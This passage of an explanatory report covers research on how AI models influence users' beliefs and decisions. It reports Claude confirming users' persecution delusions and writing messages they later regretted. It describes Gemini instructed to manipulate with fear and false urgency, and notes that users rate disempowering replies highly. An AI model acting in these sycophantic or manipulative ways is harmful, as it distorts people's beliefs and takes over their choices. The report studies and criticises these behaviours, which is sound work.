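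Researchers usually can't tell from a chat what the user values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user.

| Potential for | When it arises | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant could mislead the user about reality | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
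| Distorted value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | The user says they trust only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over actions that should reflect their values | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives a rate of 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, for severe distortion of beliefs, and a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for the other two. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations.

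Rates were higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for conversations about health or about society and culture, and below 1% for software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the severe rates in the table.

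In the worst cases of distorted beliefs, Claude told people with elaborate theories about being watched or persecuted that they were right. It agreed with what users already believed more often than it made up claims of its own. In cases of distorted action, it often wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions about when to send them. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to it, so a study that looked only for hidden persuasion would miss these cases.

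### How accurate are the ratings?

Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test because there are only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Small error rates also matter a lot when the cases being counted are rare. Suppose the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. Those errors would account for about two-thirds of the apparent cases (0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points). The study also missed some real cases, because its initial filter removed a little over 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential or risk factors. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

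### Why potential is not an effect

Sharma and colleagues explain disempowerment potential by comparing it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their health, so every appointment has the potential to disempower the patient. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that power.

A severe rating doesn't mean that Claude changed a decision. Someone who gets it to confirm a conspiracy theory may have been just as sure of it beforehand, and someone who asks for a break-up message may have already decided to break up. To estimate the effect on decisions, researchers would need to know what similar people did without Claude, or with a version that replied differently. Futurism overlooked this when it reported that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion".

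The ratings can also miss influence. Critics have pointed out that a chatbot could give someone consistently good advice while gradually weakening their habit of thinking for themselves. Each conversation might look harmless because the facts are right and the user seems happy with the suggestions. The researchers rated signs of dependence, but only as a risk factor, and they rated each conversation separately. They would notice a user who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude, but would probably miss one who had stopped making decisions alone and didn't mention it.

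Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also deliberately excludes some lost skills. They argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. That seems reasonable, but judging the quality of advice may well be such a skill, and its loss would be hard to detect in a single chat.

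### Evidence of regret

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had actually occurred. They found evidence in 0.048% of all conversations that people had adopted distorted beliefs and, in many cases, acted on them. They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

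These figures imply visible signs of harm in about 720 of the roughly 7,200 sampled conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs (about 10%), and in about 270 of the roughly 13,200 with similar potential to distort actions (about 2%). The true shares are probably higher, because people who regret what they did may never go back and tell the chatbot.

Regret is better evidence than potential, since it shows that the user acted and wishes they hadn't. But it doesn't show that the assistant changed the decision, because a person who regrets an angry message to their sister might have written an equally angry one alone. Regret also misses people who never realize they were misled. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

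In a separate sample, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those with signs that users' actions or value judgments had actually been distorted got a lower share, which is unsurprising because the signs often included regret. But users who had adopted distorted beliefs still rated the conversations highly.

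This could be a problem if companies train models on users' ratings. So the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

### A rising trend with no clear cause

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were discussing personal topics more often, but this can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

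The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, so the new models probably weren't the only cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their conversations. As models made fewer basic mistakes, people may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report, which would make conversations like these a larger share of the sample.

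Anthropic could test whether a new model is responsible by randomly giving users either that model or its predecessor. Suppose 0.076% of conversations with one model had severe potential to distort beliefs, and half that percentage with the other. By the same formula as for holdouts, detecting the difference would take about 62,000 conversations per model, if each came from a different user. Anthropic classified 24 times as many conversations for this study. The test would show how a model affects conversations, but Anthropic would still need to find out what people did afterward.

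### Following the same users for three months

OpenAI has shown that a company can track individuals over time without staff reading their chats. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, it used 25 automated classifiers to look for emotional content, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. To save computing power, the more specific classifiers ran only on conversations that the broad ones had flagged.

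The researchers also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. They linked each person's conversations through an internal identifier but kept only the category labels. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small minority triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

Over time, emotional content changed little or declined for most users, but increased steadily for a few. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else in the users' lives caused this.

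In a survey of some of the same users, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the labels capture something real.

None of the labels recorded users' decisions, but OpenAI could use the same system to record which option ChatGPT favoured, how often it did so and whether the user later reported acting on it. With a randomly assigned comparison group, this would come much closer to measuring how an assistant's influence develops.

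### Google DeepMind's trials of manipulation

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has published the most direct evidence on how its own model affects people's choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, and the company had already included some of the results in that model's card. The analyst trial at Anthropic also randomized a model's advice, but only 50 people took part.

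Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- a conversation with Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics
- a conversation with Gemini, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or make things up
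- a set of cards that favoured one side, with no AI

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. For the policy topics, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent). For investments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a smaller bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know this until the debriefing.

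| Topic | Opinions | Free action | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more with AI | More common with AI | No clear difference |
| Investments | Changed more with AI | No clear difference | More common with AI |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the health experiments, Gemini reversed more opinions than the cards when it was instructed to manipulate people. Without those instructions, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening the opinions of people who already agreed or were neutral. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they claimed to show reviews from a focus group, which may have made Gemini look weaker.

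These results therefore compare an AI that argues for an option with cards containing arguments for the same option. They don't show how much Gemini changed decisions compared with no advice.

The investment result is also ambiguous, because participants staked their bonus on whatever plan they had settled on. Some may have staked it because the conversation made them more confident, not because they had moved towards the fund that Gemini favoured.

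### Manipulative language and its effects

Akbulut and colleagues also checked how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations. An AI model found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't. Yet both versions had similar effects on opinions and actions about policy.

Tests that score only what a model writes can be misleading. If DeepMind had published only the two percentages, the first version would have seemed more than three times as dangerous. The measured effects on people don't support that conclusion, although manipulative tactics may be objectionable even when they fail.

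Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to change their opinion or act as Gemini urged in conversations where it used these appeals. But the researchers didn't randomize individual tactics, so Gemini may have used them more often with people who were already resisting.

People in India differed from those in the UK and US on most measures, while British and American participants were often similar. These comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so they don't by themselves show that the AI was more influential in one country than another. The differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country generally are to donate or sign petitions.

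The experiments also differ greatly from months of ordinary use. Each participant had one conversation about a topic chosen for the study, and both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal that a normal assistant wouldn't have. The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they used small sums of money. But they measured actions as well as opinions, so other companies could use a similar test before releasing a model.

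### The role of the UK AI Security Institute

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran the trial of personal advice, and several of them also worked on the four-week British trial of relationship-seeking AI. Neither trial measured how much the AI changed participants' decisions.

A government institute can study questions that might embarrass a company, and it can test models from several developers in the same way. But it doesn't run a popular assistant, so it can't withhold one from a random group of ordinary users or see how the rest use it for a year. It has to recruit volunteers, pay them and rely largely on what they report, unless a company or a public body gives it access to records.

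### A call for long-term measurement

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues at Google argue that AI developers should study much longer periods, because safety tests cover single moments and miss changes that build up over many conversations. For example, a user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation could be curious, but the same mentions spread over ten weekly conversations could be a sign that the person is at risk. The amount of text might be the same in both cases, so a system has to track time to tell them apart.

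Proposals include measures of how people's behaviour changes, collections of conversations that cover long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects. Simulated users are a cheap alternative to trials and records of normal use, and testing with them harms nobody. However, they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the model's training data.

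Many of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues discuss are psychological questionnaires on topics such as loneliness, dependence and values. They suggest that AI models could eventually estimate some of these from what people write, but warn that the estimates can be misleading without careful validation. Even accurate estimates wouldn't show whether a user took a job or saw a doctor.

Training a model on these measures could also backfire. If developers rewarded an assistant for making users sound more independent in their messages, it might learn to change how users write without helping them make their own decisions. Developers should keep some measures out of training so they can check whether a model has really improved.

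### What nobody seems to have published

No AI company or government institute seems to have published a holdout experiment that withheld a consumer assistant from some users for six months and recorded users' decisions. Companies may have done more in private, since they often test new features on random groups of users. Public information doesn't show whether any company has kept such groups separate for six months.

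### Why companies might or might not do it

Companies have reasons to measure how their assistants affect users' decisions. A bank whose assistant talks customers into unsuitable loans will want to know before those customers default. Good results would also be more convincing than an assurance that an assistant is helpful. The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a company that has never measured its assistant's influence would find it hard to show that the assistant complies.

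A company that finds a harmful effect has created evidence that someone could use against it in court. If it isn't sure it could fix such an effect, its lawyers may prefer that it not look. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating a company more leniently if it looks for harm, reports what it finds and acts on it.

Commercial interests can also discourage measurement. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so reducing that potential could make an assistant less popular. A company may not want to make this change alone if its rivals continue to give people what they like.

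The $915,000 estimated earlier for a six-month trial is a small sum for a large AI company, so paying participants is probably not the main obstacle. Withholding a profitable feature may cost more, and the results may come too late to affect the product. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 22 September it had added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Many users would probably have moved to a newer model before a six-month trial of Astra ended.

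Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because protecting users can make long-term research harder. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate. Keeping all conversations for years would give researchers a better sample but leave users more exposed if the data leaked. OpenAI's approach of keeping labels instead of conversations is a reasonable compromise, but labels showing that someone is lonely and dependent on a chatbot are still very sensitive.

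Researchers also disagree about consent. OpenAI's researchers believe users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. That makes sense for a trial that might make people lonelier, but it's less clear that a company needs permission to delay a new shopping feature for a random 1% of customers when it could legally delay it for all of them.

### Giving outsiders access

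Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies own most of the long-term records of how people use assistants. Companies also decide which questions to study and which results to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some unwelcome findings about their own products, but outsiders have no way of knowing what else the companies found.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the instructions they gave their classifiers, and Google DeepMind released its test materials. Other developers could use these to run similar analyses on their own assistants. Independent researchers could also use the DeepMind materials, but the classifier instructions are of limited use to them without conversations to classify.

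For long studies, letting independent researchers analyse data on the company's own servers would be better than relying on donated chat histories. The researchers could publish their plan in advance and send their code to the company, which would run it and return only totals for large groups. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend technical privacy protections and *dynamic consent*, which lets people change their minds during a study.

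Outside researchers would need users' conversations, records of those users' decisions, and records of who had access to which version of the assistant. They should also have some say in how a company releases new features, because even complete records may not be enough to measure a feature's effect unless the company randomly chooses who gets it first.
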